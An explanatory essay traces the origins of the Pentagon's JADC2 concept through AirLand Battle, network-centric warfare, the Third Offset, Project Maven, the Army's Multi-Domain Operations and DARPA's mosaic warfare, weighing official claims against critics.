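# The Ideas Behind JADC2: Multi-Domain Operations, Mosaic Warfare and the Third Offset

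## What is JADC2, and how old is the aim of linking sensors to weapons?

Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2) is the US Department of Defense's concept for sharing data among the sensors, commanders and weapons of all the US armed services, with artificial intelligence helping to sort the data and propose responses. The department set out JADC2's goals in 2019 and renamed it Combined JADC2 (CJADC2) in 2023 to include allies. Command and control (C2) is a commander's exercise of authority and direction over assigned forces, together with the people and systems that make it possible. The domains are the areas in which forces operate, namely land, sea, air, space and cyberspace.

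The services, such as the Army, Navy and Air Force, train and equip troops, and eleven combatant commands direct them in operations. Seven commands cover regions of the world and four cover functions such as transport. A commander in the Pacific therefore fights with radios, radars and missiles that several services developed separately, largely for their own purposes.

According to *Defense Command and Control* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, the Pentagon treats JADC2 as a concept to guide investment, not as a weapon programme. JADC2 has no single budget line, and the services and agencies do the work through their own projects. The department requested more than $1.4 billion for CJADC2 activities in fiscal year 2025.

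Official descriptions have not always agreed on whether JADC2 is a system or an approach. Vergun (2022), in the official news article *DOD Officials Discuss Advancements in Joint All-Domain Command, Control*, called it "a system being developed" to connect "any sensor to any shooter". A shooter is whatever acts on the target, from a missile to a jammer. The Department of Defense's *Summary of the Joint All-Domain Command & Control (JADC2) Strategy* (2022), published the same month, described an approach that would "overlay" the services' existing programmes. The second description is closer to how the department spends its money.

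### The problem JADC2 addresses

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Joint All-Domain Command and Control* (2022), a briefing for members of Congress, commanders following joint doctrine plan air operations 72 to 96 hours ahead. In its account, the land, air and maritime commanders each draw up a plan from the combatant commander's intent, with large staffs and few computer tools, and they often coordinate by telephone. Defence officials argue that a future war may leave hours, minutes or even seconds for a decision. The comparison is not exact, because the 72 to 96 hours is how far ahead staffs plan, not how long an aircraft already in the air takes to respond to a call. But the separate plans are an obstacle when a target in one domain must be hit with a weapon from another.

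Each service also built its own networks, and the Army's could not interface with those of the Navy or Air Force. Analysts in the operations centres make up for this by reading data from several displays, in different formats and at different levels of secrecy, and typing them into another system. GAO calls this the "swivel chair" method. It is slow, and it keeps the data apart, so software cannot search them together.

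Anti-access/area denial, or A2/AD, made these old inconveniences urgent. Noël explains in *The American origins of the Multi-Domain concept* that anti-access relies on long-range weapons to hinder an opponent's movement into a region, while area denial relies on shorter-range ones to restrict what forces can do once inside. China and Russia have built up missiles, air defences, jammers and cyber weapons for these purposes. These threaten both the large aircraft from which American officers watch and direct a battle and the radio links. The Pentagon had set up its communications for operations in the Middle East, relying heavily on satellites some 22,200 miles up that cope poorly with jamming. JADC2 therefore requires much more data to cross links that an enemy will be trying to cut.

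### One target report, from sensor to weapon

The Pentagon divides the process into three functions: sense, make sense and act. Suppose a satellite picks up what may be a mobile missile launcher near a coast.

The report first enters what officials call a data fabric, a shared environment with common labels and interfaces that authorised users in any service can draw from. The fabric can also hold a Navy radar track and a signal intercepted by an Air Force aircraft, without anyone having to retype the data.

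AI's main job is to make sense of the reports. It extracts and combines the relevant data, and helps to establish what the object is and what it may do next. The software then recommends a weapon, which could be an Army missile, a jammer or a cyber operation. Recommending a weapon carries more risk than sorting data, because a wrong recommendation can waste a scarce missile or send it at the wrong object.

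In the last step, a commander decides and the order goes to the chosen unit. The Department of Defense placed "the human elements of decision-making" in this step. But officials expect the new tools to require "predetermined, pre-approved, event-driven, bundled authorities", meaning permissions that commanders grant in advance, to take effect when a specified event occurs. A commander might therefore make the decision about the launcher before anyone has seen it. Where jamming has broken the links, subordinates are to rely on mission command, which means they know the senior commander's aim and choose for themselves how to achieve it.

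The public summary does not specify which steps software may carry out without a person. The US military has said it will keep people involved throughout, but the Congressional Research Service notes that commanders may still not understand a recommendation or the process that produced it. An officer with seconds to approve such a recommendation may have little basis for deciding, despite having the authority.

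Defence officials often explain JADC2 by comparing it to Uber. Uber has one app for riders and another for drivers, and an algorithm matches them by distance, travel time and number of passengers. In JADC2, the target is like the rider and the available weapons are like the drivers. The comparison conveys the central idea that nobody has to pair a sensor with a weapon in advance.

The comparison with Uber leaves out several problems, though. Riders want the driver to find them, while military targets hide and send false signals. Uber also works over cellular and Wi-Fi networks that no one is attacking. A military radio link has to balance the amount of data it carries, the delay and its resistance to jamming, because improving one tends to worsen the others. Uber sets the rules for every driver, whereas commanders have traditionally received their powers within a single domain, and sceptics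 of JADC2 ask who would decide across all of them.

### AirLand Battle

The aim of linking a distant sensor to a distant weapon is at least forty years old. In the early 1980s the US Army was looking for a way to stop a Soviet tank force that outnumbered NATO's. General Donn Starry, who headed the Army's doctrine command, argued in 1981 for an "extended battlefield". American forces would fight the units at the front and also attack the second echelon, the reinforcements waiting about 50 km behind the front, with attacks reaching as far as about 150 km. Delaying the reinforcements would give ground troops time to win locally. This idea became AirLand Battle, with the slogans "see deep" and "strike deep".

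The Army could not reach that far alone. The effort produced JSTARS, an Air Force aircraft whose radar operators found vehicles far behind the front and directed other aircraft to attack them, and ATACMS, a long-range missile that the Army fires from the ground. AirLand Battle added a connection across services, so that one service's sensors could find targets for another's weapons. But that connection depended on a few expensive systems, which the Pentagon had designed only to counter massed Soviet armour.

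Accounts differ on how joint the idea was. The Congressional Research Service describes it as a joint proposal by the Army and the Air Force. Noël writes that the Air Force never adopted the concept, and that the two services could not agree on where the Army's area ended and the Air Force's began, or which level of command should control air operations. If Noël is right, the question sceptics raise about authority in JADC2 is as old as the aim of linking sensors to weapons, and better radios would not have resolved it.

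### Network-centric warfare

In the 1990s the model changed from a pair of systems to a network. Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski briefed the Naval War College on "network-centric warfare" in June 1997, and he and John Garstka published an article on it in January 1998 in *Proceedings*, the magazine of the US Naval Institute. Cebrowski had led the Joint Staff's directorate for command, control and communications, the J-6, and Garstka was its scientific and technical adviser, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Network-centric warfare 21st century*. The same directorate later led the work on JADC2, though this does not by itself show that anyone there worked from the 1998 article.

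Kamradt and MacDonald (1998), in *The Implications of Network-Centric Warfare for United States and Multinational Military Operations*, describe the design as three linked grids. A sensor grid gathers and combines observations. An engagement grid uses these observations to employ weapons where and when commanders need them. Both connect to an information grid, which supplies the computing and communications. Cebrowski and Garstka expected the design to allow "speed of command", acting so fast that the enemy loses options before it can use them. They also expected "self-synchronization", in which well-informed units coordinate among themselves without waiting for orders.

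A small calculation in Sickert (2000), in *Network-Centric Warfare and the Operational Concepts of War*, shows why advocates thought the network mattered more than any ship or aircraft on it. If each node has a 5 per cent chance of holding a given piece of information, the chance that at least one of *n* nodes holds it is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

That chance is 5 per cent for one node, about 64 per cent for 20 and about 92 per cent for 50. The formula assumes that the nodes' chances are independent, but one cloud bank or jammer can blind many of them at once. It also covers only whether the information exists somewhere on the network. Under JADC2, finding that information in time and confirming that it is true are now tasks for AI.

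The concept already included automation. Sickert quotes Cebrowski on "high speed automated assignment of resources to need", which is close to the Uber analogy made some two decades later. *Using the War Room Process To Explore Network-Centric Warfare* (Sinex, Lilly and Harlow, 2000) reports that Cebrowski and Garstka's 1998 article held that command and control at the lower levels had to be automatic to reach the required speed, which is further than Pentagon officials now go in public. Participants in a large Navy wargame that summer agreed that machines would make many decisions about releasing weapons. They also found that speed could be excessive, since an opponent who felt cornered might turn to weapons of mass destruction.

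Part of the vision was close to working. The Navy's Cooperative Engagement Capability pooled the radars of several ships, so that one ship could fire at an incoming missile that only another had detected. This linked sensors to shooters, but only within one service and for one urgent task. Kamradt and MacDonald expected wider integration to be slow and expensive, and they warned that any node that was both unique and critical would make a tempting target. According to AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, Thomas Barnett of the Naval War College asked how well the concept would work against an opponent of nearly equal strength. The wars that followed did not settle the question, since the Iraq that American forces defeated in 2003, taking Baghdad in three weeks, had been weakened by a decade of embargo. The insurgency then made such ideas a lower priority for the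 Pentagon.

### The radio that was to connect everyone

The Pentagon was meanwhile trying to buy radios that could communicate with each other. The Joint Tactical Radio System, which began in the mid-1990s, was to replace 25 to 30 families of military radios, many of which could not. In the new sets, software would define each waveform, the way a radio transmits and receives, so that one set could do the work of many and technicians could update it without new hardware.

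The Congressional Research Service describes how meeting some of the requirements made others harder to meet. The main networking waveform needed a lot of memory and processing power. That took electricity and produced heat, and dealing with the heat made the radio bigger and heavier. In 2005 auditors found that the version for vehicles and helicopters had a range of 3 km instead of the required 10 km, and exceeded the helicopters' limits on size, weight and peak power by up to 80 per cent. The Army considered 19 different waveforms to make the radio compatible with all the older ones, and each addition required more memory and power. Security was also a problem, because the encryption ran in software, which hackers can attack, and because one radio had to handle several levels of secrecy.

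The department spent about $15 billion over 15 years before Frank Kendall, then its senior acquisition official, ended the effort in 2011. In his notice about the ground vehicle radio, Kendall wrote that the technology had been too immature for anyone to understand well the problems of scaling up mobile networks that form without fixed infrastructure, or of such networks in general. The services wanted the connection, but the effort failed because a single device had to meet everybody's needs at once, using technology that was not ready.

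### From an aircraft to a network

The Air Force returned to the problem under the name multi-domain command and control. The Uber analogy dates from this stage. The Congressional Research Service's source for it is a September 2019 article in which an Air Force official was explaining the Air Force's effort, not JADC2.

The Air Force's main project, the Advanced Battle Management System, traces directly back to AirLand Battle through JSTARS, which it was first planned to replace. In 2019 the service stopped looking for a new aircraft or radar and began to build a "cloud-like" digital environment that would use AI to give commanders nearly live data. In the first demonstration, in December 2019, it passed data from the secure communications of F-22 fighters to Army and Navy systems. In the second, an Army howitzer shot down a stand-in for a cruise missile. These trials showed that engineers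 could make particular links work across services, but provided little evidence of how such links would hold up in a war against an enemy capable of jamming them.

The name JADC2 also dates from 2019, when the aim widened from one service's project to all services and domains. "All-domain" replaced "multi-domain", a term the Army was using for its own concept, Multi-Domain Operations. The Advanced Battle Management System became the Air Force's contribution, alongside the Army's Project Convergence and the Navy's Project Overmatch. The early slogan was to connect "every sensor-to-every shooter", a goal that officials later dropped.

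The J-6 started with data rather than another universal radio, using an agreed structure for information so that different systems can exchange and use it. This avoids relying on a single device, but the data still have to travel by radio. The strategy is classified. Working from officials' public statements, the Congressional Research Service listed what the strategy might be missing: the role of communications hardware and software, the amount of data the network must carry, what an adversary would do to the network, and modularity in controlling forces.

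## What did the Third Offset and the Army's Multi-Domain Operations ask for?

Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017, led the Third Offset Strategy. He wanted the United States to regain its military advantage over China and Russia by combining new technology, above all AI and autonomous systems, with new ways of fighting. Offsetting an opponent's strength means making it less useful without matching it. For instance, a country that cannot afford as many tanks as its rival can look for inexpensive weapons that stop tanks.

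### The two Cold War precedents

Work (2015) based his case for a Third Offset on two earlier ones. "We've done this twice before. We know it works," he said in *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work*, a speech to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In the early 1950s the Soviet Union had nearly three times the conventional ground forces of the United States and its main allies. President Eisenhower thought that matching them would cripple the economy, so his administration relied on nuclear weapons. The Soviets then built up their own nuclear arsenal, which made the American nuclear threat hard to believe. From the mid-1970s the Pentagon turned to precision-guided weapons and stealth aircraft, with which it planned to destroy the Soviet second echelon, as in AirLand Battle.

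The evidence for that confidence is thin. In *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018*, a RAND Corporation study written for the Pentagon's history office, Gentile, Shurkin and colleagues (2021) point out that the Warsaw Pact never invaded, so nobody knows whether the technology would have stopped it. Work could reply that deterrence is meant to prevent an invasion, but peace in Europe is also what one would expect if the Soviets had never intended to attack. RAND adds that nobody in Eisenhower's time spoke of a "First Offset". Work's circle described past strategies as a series of offsets because it helped them persuade the department.

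One failure from the first offset concerned command and control. In 1956 the Army split each division into five dispersed "battle groups" so that they could survive on a nuclear battlefield. According to Hasik (2018), in *Beyond the Third Offset*, the communications technology of the time could not support this structure, and the Army soon returned to conventional divisions. Work told this story in 2015 when an interviewer asked how ground troops would fight under heavy attack from guided weapons. Troops would again have to spread out to survive and still combine their effects, and he admitted that the department had studied this less than the problem of breaking into a region.

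### What Work wanted from AI

Work was a retired Marine artillery officer who had spent much of the 2000s at a think tank whose wargames featured a rising China. In January 2014, as head of the Center for a New American Security, he and Shawn Brimley published *20YY: Preparing for War in the Robotic Age*. They argued that the United States was losing its near-monopoly on guided weapons and the networks that direct them. They expected the next contest to center on cheap sensors and unmanned and autonomous systems, with commercial companies driving much of the technology. Work returned to the Pentagon that May, and Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced the initiative in November.

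By then Work and two aides had drawn up five lines of effort. Under "strategy", the department would treat China and Russia as competitors instead of potential partners, a change the White House still resisted. The services would develop new operational concepts, or accounts of how they would fight. A revived research programme would look for promising technologies, and wargames would test both the technologies and the concepts. The fifth line was information management, which meant deciding which capabilities to reveal as a deterrent and which to hide for use in war.

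Work thought in terms of battle networks, which he described in *An Interview with Robert O. Work* (Eliason, 2017) as a sensor grid, a command and communications grid, an effects grid and a logistics grid. This is close to the three grids of network-centric warfare, but by then China and Russia had almost caught up in building their own networks and had spent heavily on ways to take apart the American ones. The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers, recommended putting AI and autonomy into the network to regain the lead.

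In the December 2015 speech Work set out five components.

| Component | Purpose | Work's example |
|---|---|---|
| Learning machines | Find patterns in large amounts of data, or react faster than a person can | Software that counters an unfamiliar radar signal during the mission |
| Human-machine collaboration | Help a person to decide | The F-35 pilot's helmet, which displays data from all around the aircraft |
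| Assisted human operations | Help a person to perform in combat | Wearable electronics for infantry |
| Human-machine combat teaming | Let crewed and unmanned systems fight together | An Apache helicopter working with a Gray Eagle drone |
| Autonomous weapons | Keep working under jamming and cyberattack | A small bomb that can find its target without GPS |

All five were to run on a "learning network". Work imagined seven missiles flying at a group of ships. One flies high, tracks how the ships defend themselves and reports anything new. A learning machine suggests a response, the commander approves it, and the next seven missiles launch with altered software. Work conceded that many in the department doubted anyone could perfect and protect such a network.

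Work said that only humans should decide to use lethal force, but he made an exception for defence at machine speed. His example was Israel's Iron Dome, which calculates where an incoming rocket will land and holds fire if the rocket will hit empty ground. The argument from speed is harder to accept when the target is a launcher with a crew rather than a rocket.

JADC2's emphasis on data was already present in the Third Offset. Work told Eliason that it was "critical" to connect machines through common data standards, so that they could communicate directly and a human could step in when a decision was needed. The interview was published in January 2017, two years before the department set out JADC2's goals.

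### Project Maven

Work needed an example that soldiers would understand. Greg Grant, his former special assistant, recalls that most of the department's AI projects were then "hobby projects" with no real outcome (Manea 2025, *Interview with Greg Grant*). On 26 April 2017 Work signed a memo creating the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, or Project Maven, which is separate from the Cross-Functional Team that later coordinated JADC2. American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch, and Maven was to use AI to process the footage quickly to support operations against the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria.

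The project's reliance on commercial companies soon caused a problem. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over as the main contractor. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 study from a Washington think tank, describes the system the project grew into, which shows data from many sources on one map. In 2024, it drew on 179 sources at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East. Computer vision draws a box around a possible target in live video. The user selects the target, compares the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, then orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. Officials say that this previously took eight or nine systems.

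In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. CSIS also reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, ten times what had been possible before. These figures measure speed and staffing, but CSIS gives no rate of wrong identifications, which readers would need to judge its statement that the system saves time without loss of analytical rigour.

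By 2026 Maven had become part of CJADC2. On 9 March Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that it become a programme of record, a formally approved programme with its own place in the budget. He wanted to make AI-enabled decision-making "the cornerstone of our strategy" for CJADC2. The deadline was 30 September, the end of the fiscal year, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). The department also requested $2.3 billion for fiscal year 2027 for Maven and a companion system, the Joint Fires Network. Maven had more than 100,000 users by September, up from about 20,000 in May 2025, according to Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). In November the office responsible for Maven became the Super Intelligence Office, a change ordered by President Trump, according to Vincent's *Questions about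 DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026).

Documents therefore connect the Third Offset to CJADC2 through Maven. But the clearest of them dates from 2026, so it cannot show what the people who designed JADC2 in 2019 and 2020 intended.

Maven still depends on companies that can refuse the Pentagon's terms. Its language-model functions ran on Anthropic's Claude. In 2026 Anthropic declined to allow "any lawful use" of the model or to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, which obliged contractors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work, and Anthropic went to court. Robert Work had expected commercial firms to lead in AI, and the disputes with Google and Anthropic show that such firms may also want a say in how the armed forces use it.

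### Technology without a way to fight

Critics of the Third Offset said it named technologies before anyone had worked out how to fight with them. Hasik, who taught at the National Defense University, called it "substantially a technology strategy" and saw little work on the changes in doctrine and organisation that AI would require. He also doubted that AI was a lasting American advantage, because China could draw on the same commercial research. If autonomous weapons proved good at finding concentrated forces, they might harm the Americans most, because they depend on large ports, airbases and aircraft carriers.

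Work's own remarks made it easy to reduce the Third Offset to autonomy and AI. He called for a new AirLand Battle in London in September 2015, but in Brussels the following April he talked almost entirely about those two technologies. In May 2016, in Defense One's *DOD's Third Offset Strategy* (2016), he described the strategy as "really kind of simple at its core" and then discussed AI and autonomous systems. By September he was saying that it drove him crazy when people reduced the strategy to those two things.

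*The Long Pivot* (Blythe, 2025) is equally critical, although Blythe works for the office that sponsored RAND's more favourable history. In Blythe's account, Work recognised the need for new concepts but treated them as an afterthought. The services were fighting in Afghanistan and against the Islamic State, and they had little reason to spend money on technology without a concept for how they would use it. The Joint Staff later wrote the Joint Warfighting Concept partly to fill this gap.

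Grant answers that the Third Offset was a competitive strategy, never a military one, and was intended to make the department compete with China again. He also asks what other advantage critics had in mind for a force that would fight outnumbered and far from home. That is a good argument for seeking better technology, but it does not answer the main objection because it does not explain how commanders were to use the technology.

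The Third Offset's ideas outlasted its organisation. Robert Work left the Pentagon in July 2017, and his panel of senior officials stopped meeting the next year. Yet the 2018 National Defense Strategy (NDS), issued by Defense Secretary James Mattis, replaced terrorism with competition between states as the department's primary concern. It also listed AI and autonomy among the technologies that mattered most. Gentile and colleagues count this as the Third Offset's success. Elbridge Colby, a former Pentagon strategy official, told them that the department "could not have had the NDS without the Third Offset".

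Most of these witnesses had worked on the Third Offset or the strategy that followed, and had reason to see continuity. Russia's annexation of Crimea and China's military expansion were also pushing officials in that direction, and RAND accepts that other events influenced the strategy. General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave a less flattering account that may be more useful for tracing JADC2. He remembered that for Mattis the strategy came down largely to delivering information promptly to whoever needed it, an idea Mattis kept while dropping the Third Offset name.

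### From AirLand Battle 2.0 to Multi-Domain Operations

In April 2015 Work had asked the Army for the kind of concept that his critics found missing. According to the transcript in the Department of Defense's *Army War College Strategy Conference*, he told officers that once American forces had broken into a region, they would need an "AirLand Battle 2.0" against enemies who had guided rockets and could disrupt American networks. "What does AirLand Battle 2.0 look like? I don't know," he said, and left the Army to figure it out. His one requirement was that the Army attack from many directions "across all domains", so that an enemy who adapted to one form of attack would still face the others.

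The Army published Multi-Domain Battle in 2017 and expanded it into Multi-Domain Operations (MDO) in 2018. The new name reflected a wider scope, including competition with Russia and China short of war.

It is hard to settle how much of this came from Work. Grant says that Multi-Domain Battle was "in many ways, born out of" the Third Offset, and Work has called MDO the "fruit" of having to think about equally strong competitors. But the Army also had its own reasons. General H.R. McMaster, who led its work on future concepts, had sponsored a study of Russian methods of war, and Blythe writes that the Army first designed both concepts against Russia. Work was mainly concerned with China. His request came first and may have given the Army's planners encouragement and cover, but the two efforts are also similar because both were meant to counter the same missiles and air defences.

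The December 2018 concept, *The U.S. Army in Multi-Domain Operations 2028*, starts from the "stand-off" that A2/AD creates. It keeps American forces at a distance and also separates the services from one another, so that each fights alone. The Army proposed to overcome this in three steps:

1. Penetrate: strike the enemy's long-range missiles, sensors and command posts, so that American forces can move into the region.
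2. Dis-integrate: break the links between the remaining parts of the defence. The hyphen is deliberate, because the aim is to stop the radars, launchers and headquarters from working as one system, which does not require destroying them all.
3. Exploit: move through the gaps, isolate the enemy's ground forces and defeat them, then return to competition on better terms.

These steps depend on convergence, the rapid and continuous integration of capabilities from all domains against the enemy's system. The planners contrasted this with existing practice, in which each service prepared its own part and staffs periodically combined the parts.

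Suppose an air-defence battery blocks the way into a region. A satellite finds its radar, an Air Force aircraft jams it, a cyber unit interferes with the command post and an Army missile hits the launchers. The effects have to coincide, because the battery will move or recover within minutes. The Army's missile crew therefore needs other organisations' data in a form its computers can read.

Elaine Simmons, a Pentagon official who worked on the Third Offset's reviews of military capabilities, told RAND that the Army could not rely on its own sensors because enemy defences would keep them too far from the targets. The Army therefore needed someone else's sensors and a connection to them. She concluded that anti-access/area denial (A2/AD) made multi-domain operations necessary.

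The attack on the battery would take more than data. The Army's missile passes through airspace that an air commander controls, and other headquarters control the cyber unit and the satellite. The Army and Air Force had argued over similar boundaries in the days of AirLand Battle. Somebody must have the authority to combine these units and systems, or the commanders must have agreed beforehand on what each may do. No service can meet this requirement by itself, which makes MDO a stronger argument for a joint system like JADC2 than the Third Offset's list of technologies.

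In October 2022 the Army turned the concept into doctrine with a new edition of Field Manual 3-0, *Operations*. Because doctrine guides existing units rather than describing what a future army should be able to do, the manual treats convergence as a result that commanders achieve at chosen moments by using several domains and levels of command together. This requires less of the network than the continuous integration in the 2018 concept. A revised edition in March 2025 kept MDO as the Army's operational concept.

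### Trying convergence in the desert

The Army first tried the idea at scale in Project Convergence 2020, held at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona that August and September. Satellites and aircraft looked for simulated enemy targets. The satellites sent data to a ground station in Washington state, where software helped identify the targets, and another program, FIRESTORM, recommended which weapon should attack. Army leaders said this cut the time from sensor to shooter from about 20 minutes to 20 seconds.

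The result showed that software could take over much of the work of passing on data and matching targets with weapons. A whole campaign would not necessarily run 60 times faster, since missiles take as long to fly as before and a commander may still want to check what the target is. The Army also chose the site and arranged the targets. Marine F-35 fighters took part, but most of the equipment was the Army's own, so the experiment did little to test whether the services could work together as convergence requires. The other services joined on a larger scale in 2021.

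Next Generation Command and Control is the Army's attempt to give its units such a network for everyday use. It replaces separate systems for artillery, intelligence and logistics with applications that share one body of data. In July 2025 the Army gave a team led by the defence company Anduril a contract of almost $100 million to build a prototype with the 4th Infantry Division. The work was due to run into mid-2026. The Army later chose a team led by Lockheed Martin for the 25th Infantry Division.

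An internal Army memo of September 2025 rated an early version of the Anduril prototype as a very high security risk. The Army could not control who saw which data or track what users did with them. Anduril said the memo was out of date. The weakness came from the same openness that makes the design attractive. A network that lets any unit find any target report also exposes much more data to an intruder or a careless user.

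## What is mosaic warfare, and did JADC2 adopt it?

Mosaic warfare is an idea from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon. Commanders would assemble a force for each operation from many small, cheap elements instead of relying on a few complex ships and aircraft. DARPA's August 2017 news release, *Strategic Technology Office Outlines Vision for “Mosaic Warfare”*, argued that other countries could now buy technology comparable to American satellites, stealth aircraft and guided weapons. It added that new American systems sometimes took decades to develop and that commercial electronics could make them obsolete before delivery.

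According to *DARPA Tiles Together a Vision of Mosaic Warfare* (Magnuson, 2018), Tom Burns, then director of DARPA's Strategic Technology Office, and his deputy, Dan Patt, coined the term "mosaic warfare." Burns compared existing weapons to jigsaw pieces, each designed to fit one place in one picture. Mosaic tiles can go almost anywhere, and losing a few does not ruin the picture. In one of Magnuson's examples, four F-16s facing four enemy fighters send four inexpensive drones ahead, each with a different sensor or weapon. The enemy then has to work out what eight aircraft are doing, and the Americans can accept losing half of them.

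Patt saw AirLand Battle as a forerunner with a serious flaw. It joined sensors to missiles, but he called the result "very brittle" because engineers needed years to link one system to another. The connection with the Third Offset is less certain. Patt's published biography states that he helped the deputy secretary of defense define a modernisation initiative, but it does not name the official or the initiative.

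### From kill chains to kill webs

A kill chain is the process of detecting a target, deciding whether to attack it, attacking it and checking the result. In a kill web, commanders can combine the same elements into many different chains. In a simplified example that leaves out the final check, three chains each have one sensor, one command post and one weapon, and an enemy destroys one element of each chain.

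| | Chain 1 | Chain 2 | Chain 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Lost | Works | Works |
| Command post | Works | Lost | Works |
| Weapon | Works | Works | Lost |

If the chains are separate, none of them works, although six of the nine elements have survived. If every sensor can reach every command post, and every command post can reach every weapon, the number of usable routes is

2 × 2 × 2 = 8

This assumes that all the links work, which an enemy with jammers will try to prevent. The eight routes also share elements, so their chances of survival are not independent. Suppose each remaining element has a 90 per cent chance of surviving the next attack. At least one route remains if at least one sensor, one command post and one weapon survive, which has a probability of (1 − 0.1²)³, or about 97 per cent. Treating the routes as independent would give 99.997 per cent, understating the risk of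 total failure about a thousandfold.

The web also needs more connections. The three separate chains use six links, while the full web uses 18. If every pair of *n* systems must connect, the web needs n(n − 1)/2 connections, which is 45 for ten systems and 4,950 for a hundred. Writing and testing each one by hand would be impractical, and DARPA devoted much of its work to avoiding that.

### DARPA's projects

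The Congressional Research Service describes mosaic warfare as a series of DARPA projects and highlights three purposes. One is to turn raw satellite intelligence into target information that a missile, jammer or cyber unit can use. Another is to let systems with incompatible radios and message formats communicate. The third is to keep aircraft and missiles from colliding in shared airspace without a large staff tracking them by hand.

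The message software, STITCHES, got furthest toward adoption. In October 2020 Timothy Grayson, Burns's successor, told the defence news site Breaking Defense that military operators had chosen combinations of systems and challenged DARPA to connect them. STITCHES wrote the necessary software in about 45 minutes. The Air Force used it in its Advanced Battle Management System trials and by July 2021 had begun to take it over from DARPA.

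The ASTARTE project addressed wasted airspace. Staffs reserve separate lanes for aircraft, missiles and artillery shells, and Grayson said that as much as 95 per cent of the airspace may be empty at a given moment. If software could confirm that another unit's lane was clear, a commander could fire a missile through it.

Both tools still require people who understand the connections. Grayson wanted the services to create what he called a "combat support Geek Squad" to run STITCHES behind the planning room, according to Federal News Network. The Congressional Research Service lists the immaturity of such software as the main risk, along with the difficulty of sharing data among systems cleared for different levels of secrecy.

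### Human command and machine control

*Mosaic Warfare* (Clark, Patt and Schramm, 2020) describes how a commander might run such a force. The Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a Washington think tank, published the study. DARPA sponsored it, and Patt had helped to invent the idea, so its favourable findings need more scrutiny than an independent study's would.

They call the method "human command and machine control". A commander decides on the overall approach, then enters the tasks and an estimate of the enemy's strength. The software identifies which units it can still reach, and the commander chooses which of them to make available. Those units "bid" for the tasks with data on their position, condition and abilities, much as Uber looks for a suitable driver nearby. The software then proposes one or more plans. If the commander dislikes them all, he or she can change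 the tasks and run the software again.

In mosaic warfare, the surviving communication links determine who commands which units, whereas armed forces usually settle the chain of command first and then try to build a network that supports it. When jamming splits a large force into pieces, the officer in each piece takes charge of the units they can still contact, and software does the work of the missing staff.

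CSBA tested the idea in three wargames set in about 2035. One team planned in the usual way and had the force that existing Pentagon plans would produce. The other had a mosaic force of roughly equal overall capability, which CSBA created by moving about $100 billion of projected procurement money into smaller units. The hardest game was an attack on an enemy's missiles and radars in Tanzania and Kenya.

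Only the mosaic team achieved its aims in that game. It lost more units, but they were mostly small or unmanned, and together they cost less than a third as much as the other team's losses. It also planned faster and more consistently throughout. The software gave its players what they considered "85 percent solutions", which they then adjusted.

These results depend on generous assumptions. CSBA assumed that engineers had solved the problems of logistics, communications, autonomy and the control software, although the games did include some jamming. The mosaic team had more people, which may have helped it plan more actions at once. It was also the only team with the planning software, so the games can't show how much of the benefit came from small units and how much from a better tool. Clark and colleagues accept that the traditional team might have planned faster with a tool of its own.

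The enemy followed a script, so the games could not test the central claim that complexity confuses an opponent. CSBA scored complexity by counting the possible combinations of sensors, command posts and weapons, as in the illustration above. The mosaic force scored far higher, but this was almost guaranteed, because splitting a force into more parts produces more combinations. A real opponent might ignore most of them and attack the radio links or the fuel supply.

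Such a force may also make deterrence harder. Clark and colleagues warn that an adversary could mistake an unfamiliar, shifting deployment for weakness or preparation to attack, and strike first. Such deployments might also lead allies to doubt American resolve. NUPI's *Mosaic Warfare* (2022), a Norwegian study, also warns of escalation and calls the concept speculative.

### How much of it reached JADC2

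The Congressional Research Service lists mosaic warfare among JADC2 efforts, beside the Army, Navy and Air Force projects. *Mission (Command) Complete* (McGiffin, 2024) does too, but its list has the same six entries in the same order and probably comes from the Research Service's. The Air Force's use of STITCHES, a DARPA tool, in a JADC2 project is firmer evidence. The Pentagon's chief data officer also appeared with Grayson, Patt and Clark at a Hudson Institute event in August 2021, *Implementing Mosaic Warfare and Decision-Centric Operations* (2021), so the two groups were clearly in contact.

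However, adopting a tool is different from adopting the concept. Mitchell Institute's *Restoring America's Military Competitiveness* describes mosaic warfare as a force design that would change what the services buy and how they organise. JADC2 overlays the services' existing programmes and does not require them to replace large platforms with small ones. The Department of Defense's public summary of the JADC2 strategy mentions neither mosaic warfare nor DARPA. Grayson thought mosaic warfare suited JADC2's aims, but Federal News Network called it "radically different" from the Pentagon's approach at the time.

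Clark and Patt, two advocates of mosaic warfare, sharply criticized JADC2 in *JADC2 May Be Built To Fight The Wrong War* (Breaking Defense, January 2021). They argued that China was gaining territory and influence by steps short of war, while JADC2 seemed designed to deliver massed fire in a large war that might never come. They also thought that connecting every sensor to every shooter would repeat the failure of network-centric warfare. In their view, jamming would break the links, and most of the equipment would be irrelevant to any particular fight. They wanted software that gave a commander more options with whatever forces remained in contact.

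Clark and Patt did welcome the fact that the head of the Joint Staff's J-6 had just described JADC2 as a way of making decisions, which they preferred to a plan for connecting everything. But the strategy summary of March 2022 did not satisfy them. In *The Pentagon should focus JADC2 on warfighters, not service equities*, Clark and Patt (2022) asked the department to start with a smaller set of force combinations, using units already in a region or on their way there. They cited Ukraine, where soldiers had improvised networks from drones, anti-tank missiles, mobile phones and Starlink satellite terminals (reproduced in Acquisition Talk, *There's no time for a top-down approach to JADC2*, 2022).

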